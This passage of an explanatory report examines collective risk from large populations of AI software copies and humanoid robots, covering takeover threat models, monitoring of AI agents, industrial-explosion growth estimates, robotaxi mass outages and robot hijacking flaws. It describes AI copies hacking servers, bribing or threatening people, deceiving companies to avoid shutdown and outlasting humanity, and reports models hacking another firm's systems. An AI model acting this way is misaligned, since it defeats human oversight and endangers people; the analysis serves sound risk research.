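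### Does the danger depend on the number?

Karnofsky focused on the number of AIs because he wanted an argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described how a superintelligent system might break into computers around the world, manipulate people and develop new weapons. If one system could do all that, the argument would not need hundreds of millions of AIs.

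Karnofsky also does not think that people would be safe if they ran only a few human-level systems. One copy that broke into enough servers could start more copies of itself, recruit a few people and earn money to rent more computers. On this view, the number of copies running today matters less than the number that the world's computers could run. Most of those computers are outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used a tenth or somewhat more of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

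Large numbers are also not enough by themselves. If a model can't find a way into a secure network, a million copies of it may all fail for the same reason, whereas a million different people would try more approaches. Copies that work for rival owners act together only if they choose to cooperate, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. His conclusion would still hold if the true figure were 30 million instead of 300 million, but not if the copies lacked the necessary skills, if people could reliably switch them off, or if they refused to work together.

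### Power without hands

In response to the common objection to such arguments that software cannot act physically, the philosopher Toby Ord says that an AI could gain power through words and money, without any robots. Presidents and chief executives also rarely do anything physical to get their orders carried out. Karnofsky suggests that software could get people to act for it by paying them, threatening them or promising them a good position later. These allies could rent property and servers in their own names. The software could also operate robots and military equipment remotely.

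He also points to these allies in answering the objection that people could simply unplug the servers. He thinks copies would try to secure a base where nobody could shut them down, either on property that allies held for them or inside a company whose computers showed false information about what they were doing. This is speculation, and it requires many successful deceptions in a row. But software has already done harm without a body, though far short of seizing power. Ghaffary writes that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

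As Ord points out, an AI might not need robots to gain power, but robots could still make power easier to gain and keep. Human allies can refuse, make mistakes, demand more money or go to the police, and if a plot needs thousands of them, any one could expose it. A robot controlled by the AI would do the physical work without having to be persuaded.

### The two kinds of copy side by side

| | Software copies | Humanoid robots |
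|---|---|---|
| Time to add one | Seconds to minutes if a computer is free | Days or weeks for parts, assembly and delivery |
| Cost to add one | A share of a chip, plus electricity | About $3,000 for the cheapest models, far more for strong ones, plus upkeep |
| Scarce input | AI chips and electricity | Motors, hands, batteries and factory capacity, plus chips for the controller |
| Visibility | Low, since outsiders can't see what a data centre is running | High for the body, low for the controller inside it |
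| Ease of recall | Quick on the owner's servers, very hard once someone has taken a copy elsewhere | Quick if the robot obeys a stop command, otherwise someone must go and get it |
| Reach | Any connected computer, anywhere in the world | Wherever the robot can walk before its battery runs out |
| Speed | Potentially many times human thinking speed | Limited by motors, balance and the objects it handles |
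| After destruction | The owner restarts it from a backup | A factory has to build another |
| What only this kind can do | Work on millions of computers at once, move between continents in seconds | Lift, carry, repair, block a door or restrain a person |

The row on cost needs qualifying because software copies, which people often describe as free, are cheap only if the chips to run them already exist and have no more valuable use. An H100 using a tenth of its capacity performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, exactly the computing power Karnofsky gives for running one copy. Dean expected an H100-equivalent to cost about $20,000 to own in 2026, nearly seven times the starting price of PrimeBOT's personal robot.

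The existing 20 million H100-equivalents, however, could run 20 million such copies, or 400 for every existing humanoid robot, and the owners of these chips can switch them from one job to another within minutes. Software is also cheaper per task when it can do the work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while a programmer would cost $50 to $100.

A large data centre is easy to find, but nobody can tell from the street whether the copies running inside are planning a crime or writing advertisements. Anthropic can see what copies on its own systems are doing, and Mint describes how. An automatic monitor checks every action by the 30,000 agents before it happens. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what the agents have done and flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further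 automated checks. Only about 50 cases a week reach a person, so other software does almost all the supervision of these copies.

A robot is much easier to notice than a copy of AI software. People nearby can report that a robot is blocking the stairs without access to a company's records, but they can't tell by looking at it whether its controller changed last night. An inspector who only counts robots therefore learns very little about what they will do.

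Both kinds of copy are hard to recall, but for different reasons. A company can stop the software on its own servers almost at once, but if a thief or the software itself has copied the model to other computers, the company has to find every one of them. Robots can't multiply this way, and a robot locked in a warehouse stays there, but collecting them is slow. If ten million robots ignored the stop command and 10,000 crews each collected ten a day, the job would take 100 days, even if the robots didn't resist.

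### Where software and robots meet

A robot's controller is itself a copy of software, so the table's two categories overlap. A capable robot needs both a body, which a factory makes slowly, and a controller, which its maker can copy quickly. A remote update can install a better controller in robots that owners bought years earlier, so the number of capable robots can rise suddenly.

Robot controllers also compete with other AI systems for chips. If a robot with human-level abilities needs Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a billion of them would need about a billion H100-equivalents, 50 times the world's present stock. If each robot needed only as much computation as GPT-5 needs to match the pace of human thought, a billion would need about 8 to 50 million. The computation needed for text is a poor guide to that needed for vision and movement, so the true figure could fall anywhere between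 these estimates or outside them. If it is near the high estimate, chips would limit the number of capable robots long after their bodies became cheap to build.

Connecting AI software to robots also removes weaknesses from both. Software that controls robots doesn't need to persuade people to do its physical work. Robots connected to software on a server can use abilities that would not fit on board, and the same robot can run a controller trained for wiring in the morning and one trained for plumbing in the afternoon. The connection also creates a new weakness, because shutting down the server stops every robot that depends on it. Robots whose controllers run on board are not immediately affected, so an emergency plan for a large fleet has to cover both the servers and the robots themselves.

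### The comparison in the three cases

Software is currently by far the larger population. The 50,000 humanoids can do about as much work as 450 people working around the clock, or 1,350 working eight-hour days. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI alone is over 5,000 times as high, and even the bottom of its range is nearly 300 times as high. The robot and software figures cover different tasks, so they do not measure danger on a common scale, but they show where most of the capacity is. A hostile AI that needed physical help today would do better to hire or deceive people than to seize scattered humanoids, most of which can't work without an operator. Someone assessing collective risk now should focus mostly on software and treat the robots mainly as a local hazard.

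In the ten-million case, the populations are much closer. Ten million capable robots amount to 16 million person-equivalents under the earlier assumptions, compared with 20 million software copies if every AI chip in the world today ran one at Karnofsky's cost. There will probably be many more chips by then, since three years of growth at Dean's rate would increase their number 11-fold. Even so, the robots could matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they can do physical work that the software cannot. A group of software copies that previously needed thousands of human accomplices might need very few if it gained control of one maker's fleet, for instance through a malicious update. At this scale, robots and software need to be assessed together, and how strongly they are connected matters as much as the size of either population.

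In the billion case, it makes little sense to ask which population is more dangerous, because the robots would be helping to build the data centres that run the software, and the software would be controlling the robots and designing their successors. People could interrupt this arrangement only until the robots became self-sufficient.

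## Estimating how fast robots could multiply and when they could do without people

No robot can build another robot by itself. A humanoid contains motors, batteries, cameras, chips and 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. A reducer is a precision gear that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Making one takes machine tools and good steel, and making the steel takes a furnace, ore and electricity. But a large enough group of mines, power plants and factories could produce all of these things, including its own machine tools and the robots that work there. If robots did all the labour, the group could build another like it without help from people.

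Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought call this kind of growth an industrial explosion in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. Because most existing equipment suits human operators, they expect humanoids to do much of the early work before machines of other shapes take over. The speed of growth depends on how quickly the whole group can double, and hardly at all on how long one robot takes to assemble.

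### Two rough estimates of the doubling time

For their first estimate, Davidson and Hadshar compare what factories produce with what they are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion turned out $1 billion of new equipment a year, the stock of equipment could double in a year. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines, which gives 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. (The note prints "bn" for both figures, an evident slip that doesn't affect the ratio.)

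The doubling time would be longer than this because complex factories often take more than a year to build, and because the division leaves out the cost of human labour, which is roughly half the cost of producing equipment. Davidson and Hadshar think that cheaper robot labour and factories running day and night would more than make up for this. They also expect AI managers to raise productivity enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

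The productivity correction has the largest effect on the estimate and the least evidence behind it, since nobody has yet run a factory this way. However, the division overstates the doubling time, because it treats new equipment as idle until the doubling is complete. If the equipment started producing at once, the same figures would give 1.4 years instead of two. A more serious problem is that manufacturers buy electricity, ore and transport from other industries, whose equipment would have to double as well.

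Their second estimate is how long a robot would take to earn the cost of another robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much work, and matching the most productive workers would double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If a robot costs $100,000, it could pay for a copy of itself in five months.

That price leaves out two costs of growing quickly. A manufacturer normally spreads the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in one year, that year's robots would have to cover the whole cost of the factory, which would be ten times as high per robot. With a doubling time of two years, it would be five times as high, but a robot would also earn about five times its price in that time, which would roughly cover the increase. Building factories faster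 also costs more, and a five-month doubling would require them to go up in weeks instead of a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that human planning and management make up half the cost of a robot and that AI could do this work almost for free.

The second method also gives about a year or less, although they trust it less than the first. They estimate about a year in the main text, but at the end of the appendix they expect "a few years" for the first doublings, so the note supports a range better than any single figure.

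### Binder's calculation from US industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used data on the whole American economy in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). His main source is the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aircraft makers, for example, show how much aluminium they use, and those for aluminium smelters show how much electricity and ore they use. The latest full set covers 402 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry holds.

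The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The method may be less accurate for an economy without workers, which would differ from the 2017 economy far more than the 1950 economy differed from that of 1945.

To turn the tables into a growth rate, Binder uses a model by the mathematician John von Neumann. It gives the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. When an economy grows steadily, its output has three uses:

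**output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use**

Suppose an economy makes only one good, which serves as both material and machine, and needs $1 of machines for every $1 of yearly output. If each dollar of output uses up 45 cents of material and wears out 5 cents of machines, 50 cents are left for new machines, so the growth rate is 0.5 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.4 years.

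With many goods, the equation must hold for each one. In matrix form, this is **x = Ax + Dx + gKx**, where x lists the output of every industry, g is the growth rate, and A, D and K give the materials, replacements and equipment that each industry needs per dollar of output. Only one mix of industries solves the equation with every output positive, and its growth rate is the maximum, because any other mix eventually runs short of something. QuantEcon's online lesson *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* includes code that first checks whether each good is produced by at least one activity. Labour would fail that check today because no industry manufactures workers, but robots and AI would remove this obstacle.

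Binder gives the details in the first part of his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that robots and AI can replace all workers but that production methods otherwise stay as they are. Converting his growth rates gives these doubling times, in years, with each row adding a further cost or delay:

| What the calculation includes | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with maintenance stops | Plants never stop |
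|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in building and installation | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In his essay, Binder sums up the results as a doubling roughly every year, or well under two years with construction delays. He says an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. This looks optimistic. Reinvesting half of output roughly halves the growth rate, so 20 months implies a ten-month doubling at full reinvestment, but the table gives 14 months for day-and-night operation with delays. If people keep consuming and factories take time to build, two to three years is a better estimate of the doubling time with unchanged technology.

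Even three years is extremely fast for a whole economy. Binder's explanation is that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be pointless without people to staff them, but an automated economy could also build robots to do that work.

The result is not very sensitive to the price of robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time at today's operating hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Results for other rich countries are similar. He repeated the simplest version of the calculation for 18 rich countries and, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data, got doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years. He did not include China, where nearly all humanoids come from. In the comments on the series, he says he could not find reliable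 Chinese data but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

Energy is a more serious constraint. Binder calculates that building the equipment for a fourfold larger economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. Ignoring construction delays, an economy with factories running day and night would double in about 1.4 years on nuclear power and about 1.5 years on solar. The solar figure is based on four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a commenter that this is not enough. However, factories not designed around human workers could be more productive. The third part of the series allows for such changes and estimates a maximum rate of one doubling every four to eight months.

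These calculations also expose a weakness in the payback method, which is that a robot's own payback time indicates how much investors would want robots but not how soon they could have them. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. Yet the economy he models takes about a year to double, because robots make up only 1.4% of its output and everything else has to grow with them. The fourth part also uses payback times, but calculates them for whole industries and includes their suppliers. The industry that takes longest to replace itself limits the rest.

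### From 50,000 robots to a billion

Ten million robots are 200 times the present stock, which means 7.6 doublings. A billion are 20,000 times the present stock, or 14.3 doublings. The time this takes depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Basis | Years to ten million | Years to a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Growth of humanoid production, 2022–2025 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar; Binder with full reinvestment | 8 | 14 |
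| 2.2 years | Binder with delays and consumption | 17 | 31 |
| 6 years | Last doubling of all the world's robots | 46 | 86 |

The first row describes what humanoid makers have recently achieved, but it is a poor guide to the next 14 doublings. Denain and Rivière point out that output grows easily from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, and that most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The last row, from Davidson and Hadshar, covers robots of every kind made by a human workforce. The two middle rows apply only once robots can do the work themselves, which they can't yet.

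Growth might also speed up as makers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubled after every three, and the first doubling took a year, the world would have ten million robots after about five years and a billion less than a year later. This rule gives an infinite number of robots after six years, so it must break down before then. Davidson and Hadshar base a rough speed limit on animals. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Whether or not machines ever come close to that, anyone who plans to write the rules for a billion robots after seeing how ten million behave might have only months to do it if growth accelerates. A steady doubling every year would allow almost seven years.

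### Why existing factories could outrun the arithmetic

Most of the early robots would come from factories that people have already built, and world industry is huge compared with 50,000 humanoids. The doubling arithmetic leaves out these factories and counts only robots made by other robots.

The second part of Binder's series models this transition for the United States. If plants run day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Yearly doubling from 50,000 would give 800,000 after four years and about 13 million after eight. The rest of the economy changes much more slowly. Energy production takes about four years to double the first time, because power plants need a lot of equipment and the economy already makes so much electricity that there is little slack. The second doubling takes about two years. So the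 ten-million case could arrive while people still run most mines and power plants.

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a more extreme version of the investor and writer's rule of thumb that car factories could switch to making robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which together weigh 135 billion kilograms. If half of that capacity went into robots weighing 80 kilograms each, the factories could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion and thinks possible within five years. He calculates that without converted car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled every year.

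Weight is a crude measure of what a factory can make. Denain and Rivière counted parts instead and found that the world's suppliers currently make enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making a billion robots a year would take 2,000 times as many. One of Todd's readers objected that robots are more like surgical machines, which technicians still assemble by hand, than like cars, and guessed that mass production would take 20 years.

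Wartime production supports a fast start, but it doesn't support Todd's figure of a billion. A commenter on the forum copy of Todd's essay estimated that combat aircraft output rose about tenfold in one to two years during the Second World War, then roughly doubled each year. Denain and Rivière point out that American synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with massive government funding.

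Denain and Rivière also work through a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual jobs and demand jumps at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. By the end of 2030, makers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, especially with reducers. At 5 to 10 million a year, the stock would reach 10 million in another year or two at most. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers run everything, and they leave out robots that build robots, so their figures are the best available guide to the early years but not to later ones.

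### What the estimates take for granted

All these calculations start from the point where AI can do human work. The introduction to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, includes the criticism that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but said very little about how likely it is. Binder writes that current AI is not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

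He does argue that AGI would soon lead to capable robots. An AI that could do every remote job would have to master spatial reasoning and real-time control, since jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require them. He also doesn't think that bodies are the obstacle. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that simple hands can do skilled work under a good controller, but weaker evidence that a robot could do it cheaply, all day and for years. NEO was slow at a simple errand even with a person steering it.

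Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do them, so if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That growth would take a little over four doublings, which at one doubling a year leaves about four years to automate the remaining tasks. The reply works for jobs that most people can learn quickly, but not for specialized work such as running a chip factory, which a laid-off driver couldn't take over.

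Commenters on the series suspected that chips would slow growth, since chip factories are complex and take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that he had not studied them in detail. Chips could still limit growth even if they are a small share of the cost, because a robot is useless without a controller chip. However, Dean forecasts that the stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year, slightly faster than yearly doubling, so chips need not be the slowest part at first.

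The economist Ben Jones, quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, raises a related objection. One combine harvester can bring in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but the main effect of mechanizing farming was to make food cheap, and farming shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. This is a strong argument against expecting GDP to explode. It matters much less for collective risk, which depends on how many robots exist and what they can do rather than on what they cost.

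Another commenter asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of what they make to keep up with rivals. Todd points out that billions of people do physical work and thinks demand could reach a billion robots a year. Either source of demand would be enough for the billion case, but demand for endless further doublings is harder to explain without an arms race or a similar contest.

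Binder thinks slow adoption and regulation are more likely to delay growth than to prevent it. He considers a few years of slow adoption trivial next to the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for someone forecasting the century, but a government that has to write safety rules would find those years very useful. He also argues that a ban in one state or country would move the factories elsewhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer. This argument seems most convincing for the later stages. Early on, robot builders would still depend on a limited number of reducer and chip makers, and governments could restrict what those firms sell.

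### When could robots do without people?

Self-sufficiency requires much more than rapid economic growth, which can happen while people still do a few essential jobs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra's test is whether AI systems could keep running and increasing their numbers if a plague killed every human. They would have to mine quartz, make chips, repair power plants and deal with whatever else broke.

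Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He also gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about how far away a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities is and whether it could ever do the last few percent of human jobs. Little of the gap between them concerns how fast robots could multiply. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from that prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots, and the 14 years that yearly doubling takes to produce a billion falls within that range.

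Cotra thinks today's humanoids are held back more by their controllers than by their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying. Lee's favourite example is the delivery robots from the company Starship, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They needed no major hardware breakthrough and seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate, but they still have not done so.

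Missing knowledge might be another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists have unwritten knowledge about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. This reply is persuasive for chip factories, where the profits are large, but less so for the many small suppliers they depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work.

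The two also disagree about how many people an almost self-sufficient system would need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand could be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee expects far more, possibly tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He accepts, though, that AI could run a society by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that directing people this way could raise physical output about tenfold, through better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs.

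Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. That number roughly tripled in the first nine months of 2026, which favours Cotra's forecast. But few of the new humanoids replace workers, and Lee also wants to see robots become cheaper and easier to repair. So far, the evidence should move his forecast slightly earlier, but not close to hers.

Cotra's second reason for her shorter forecast is that a superintelligent AI might skip humanoids and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that even very capable AI could develop such a technology quickly. Forecasts based on robot shipments don't cover this route, so a low count of humanoids doesn't rule it out.

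### Why an AI would need robots to replace humanity

An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people would soon lose its electricity. Cotra therefore regards self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI to wipe out humanity in pursuit of its own goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay on an online forum, argues more specifically that an AI would need an independent robot industry only if it wanted to outlast humanity. It could destroy both humanity and itself without robots, and it could rule by enslaving people.

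The essay describes an AI that secretly takes over one country through human puppets, builds such an industry there in about a year and then attacks the rest of the world. A year looks far too short, because in Binder's model energy production alone takes about four years to double, even with a whole country's industry behind it. Other countries could also discover the project and attack it in the meantime, and the essay acknowledges that an industry comparable in size to the world economy would be hard to hide.

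However, an AI might not have to hide anything. If companies were already building robots and automated factories for profit, the infrastructure would grow openly, with the approval of investors and governments, and an AI could wait for it. The visibility of robot factories helps protect against a secret project, but it offers very little protection when companies are building them openly anyway.

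The 50,000 humanoids that exist today would be no use to an AI trying to outlast humanity, since most would stop within days if nobody charged or repaired them. Ten million capable robots might provide enough hours of labour. Under the earlier assumptions, they could do the work of about 78 million employees, and Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep the world's AI systems running. But the robots would also need to have the right skills, be in the right places and make their own replacements. Todd assumes that a robot lasts three years in constant use, so a fleet that could not make its own chips and reducers would be gone soon after that.

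Even a billion robots would not be self-sufficient if their industry still depended on people for a few essential jobs. Those people would have leverage only as long as they could refuse to work. Cotra points out that once AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might get them by threatening some and recruiting others. She would like researchers to map every step of AI production, estimate how many people it still requires and track how that number changes. For a large robot population, the map should also show how long the robots could keep running on stored parts if all those people refused to work at the same time.

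## Checking for shared faults and mass hijacking

Long before robots can operate without people, ten million of them could cause society-level harm if enough failed on the same day. Copies share software and updates, may share the operators they ask for help, and respond in the same way to the same storms and power cuts.

### Why the average hides the danger

If each of the ten million robots has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a disabling fault, and the faults are independent, about ten robots fail each day, or 3,650 a year. The daily number varies so little that a day with 30 or more failures would come about once in 11,000 years, so a small repair service can cope.

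Now suppose that robots never fail individually, but a shared fault disables five million of them at once every 1,370 years (about 500,000 days) on average. That also works out to about 3,650 failures a year. The owner of a single robot couldn't tell the difference either, because a fault that disables half the robots once in 500,000 days gives each robot a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day.

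| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Chance that a particular robot fails today | One in a million | One in a million |
| Failures in an ordinary year | About 3,500 to 3,800 | None |
| Worst day in 20 years | About 24 failures | 98.5% chance of no failures, 1.5% chance of five million |

Tests of single robots, however thorough, can't distinguish these two situations. The fleet's safety record is even more misleading, because the fleet with the shared fault will probably have a perfect record for decades. If a fleet has had no mass failure, the highest plausible yearly rate at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of years observed, by a standard statistical rule. Twenty perfect years therefore rule out a mass failure every six years, but not one every ten. Ruling out one in 1,370 years would take over 4,000 years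 of observation, and every update to the controller would restart the count.

The figure of 1,370 years just makes the averages match and is not an estimate of how often fleets fail. Driverless taxis, the nearest thing yet to a large fleet of robots moving among the public, had two mass stoppages within four months.

### Taxis that stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in the city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers climbed out, but others were afraid to because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger waited for help that never came, after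 a message on the taxi's screen said it would arrive within five minutes.

Fortune (2026) reports that the stoppage trapped passengers for up to two hours and that the Chinese government suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide a few weeks later. An isolated crash rarely has consequences on that scale. Wang suggests in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that system-wide failures may be harder for operators to handle than single accidents.

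A better-documented case occurred in San Francisco a few months earlier, and the cars there had no defect in the usual sense. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in doubtful cases a car could send a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks early on and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet.

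*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. In 96% of these cases the car drove on without anyone having to retrieve it, but in at least 63 someone had to move it manually. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled taxis, apparently because it counted stops as cars.

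A few badly placed cars were enough to obstruct the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The SFMTA cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that staff were too busy to record many incidents.

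The cars' shared weakness was the limited number of people who could answer their requests. Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars it has for each remote operator, according to the SFCTA. In the ten-million case, if each robot needs one minute of human help a day and the requests arrive evenly, about 7,000 people on duty can answer them all. If a storm makes one robot in ten request help within the same hour, those 7,000 people need well over two hours to clear the queue, even with no other requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that companies should have backup operators for such emergencies.

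Waymo instead emphasised a software remedy, an update that gave the whole fleet more information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the queue, but it also moves more of the decision into software that every car shares. If the new instructions contain a mistake, many cars will make it during the next power cut, with fewer people checking them.

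Stopping is usually safest for a single robot that can't handle a situation, but it can be a poor choice when hundreds do it at once. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the taxis in San Francisco were blocking other taxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars stood in traffic after the city's fireworks for so long that some ran out of power, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*.

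Humanoids would be easier to clear from a street, but they might stop while a pan is on the stove or while they are lifting a patient out of bed. A controller that freezes when something goes wrong is therefore not always safe, even for a single robot.

### What security researchers have found

Most accidental faults make robots stop or make mistakes, but an intruder may be able to control what they do. Much of the evidence on this concerns Unitree, which made about a third of existing robots.

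In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws that could give an intruder complete control of two Unitree humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two of the company's four-legged robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes this as the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The researchers warned that a compromised robot could take over other Unitree robots within radio range, and that these could then do the same, without human involvement. According to Particle.news' *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections*, Unitree replied that it had completed most of the fixes.

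The four models look very different, but they share firmware, the basic software built into a machine. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the US government's record of one of the flaws, this is why the flaw affected all four. Someone who bought a humanoid and a robot dog from Unitree would have had the same weakness in both.

Later that year, security researchers took control of a G1 on stage at GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai. The humanoid struck a mannequin on the head at a spoken command, and the attack then spread to other robots nearby. This account comes from *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a paper by the investment firm Activant Capital. The demonstration shows that such an attack can work under prepared conditions, but it is weak evidence of how far one would spread among robots in ordinary use.

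Olivier Laflamme published another attack in August 2026, against the G1 EDU, a separate version of the G1. He showed that it could spread from robot to robot, but he tried this with only two robots in one room. In July, Unitree had already changed its cloud service in a way that broke the attack as he had demonstrated it, but the route remained open to anyone who already held credentials for a particular robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). At the end of August, no firmware version had been confirmed to remove the flaws. Unitree released one on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), but Laflamme had not checked it himself.

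How far an attack of this kind spreads depends on how many other robots each compromised robot infects before someone stops it. If the average is two, one robot becomes three after the first round and seven after the second, and all ten million are infected within 23 rounds. If the average is a half, the outbreak dies out after about two robots in total. According to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, a chain reaction is hardest to dismiss in warehouses, laboratories and campuses, where dozens of robots may work close together. Robots in separate homes would rarely come within range of one another. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly says that the spread of an attack using the 2025 flaws would depend on how owners had set up and updated their robots.

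Distance doesn't protect robots when the flaw is in a maker's cloud service. In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao described such a flaw in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a hacker congress. It let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. A weakness on the maker's server is a greater danger to a large fleet than robots infecting each other, because an intruder can reach every robot directly.

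Robot vacuum cleaners show how large that reach can be. A researcher known as tokay0 found that a credential from one Shark vacuum could command other people's machines. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought and took control of the second. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that over 24 hours he also saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region of Amazon's cloud, and that about 674,000 machines responded to a probe. He did not take over those machines, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many an intruder might have reached. But 674,000 is more than 13 times the number of humanoid robots in existence.

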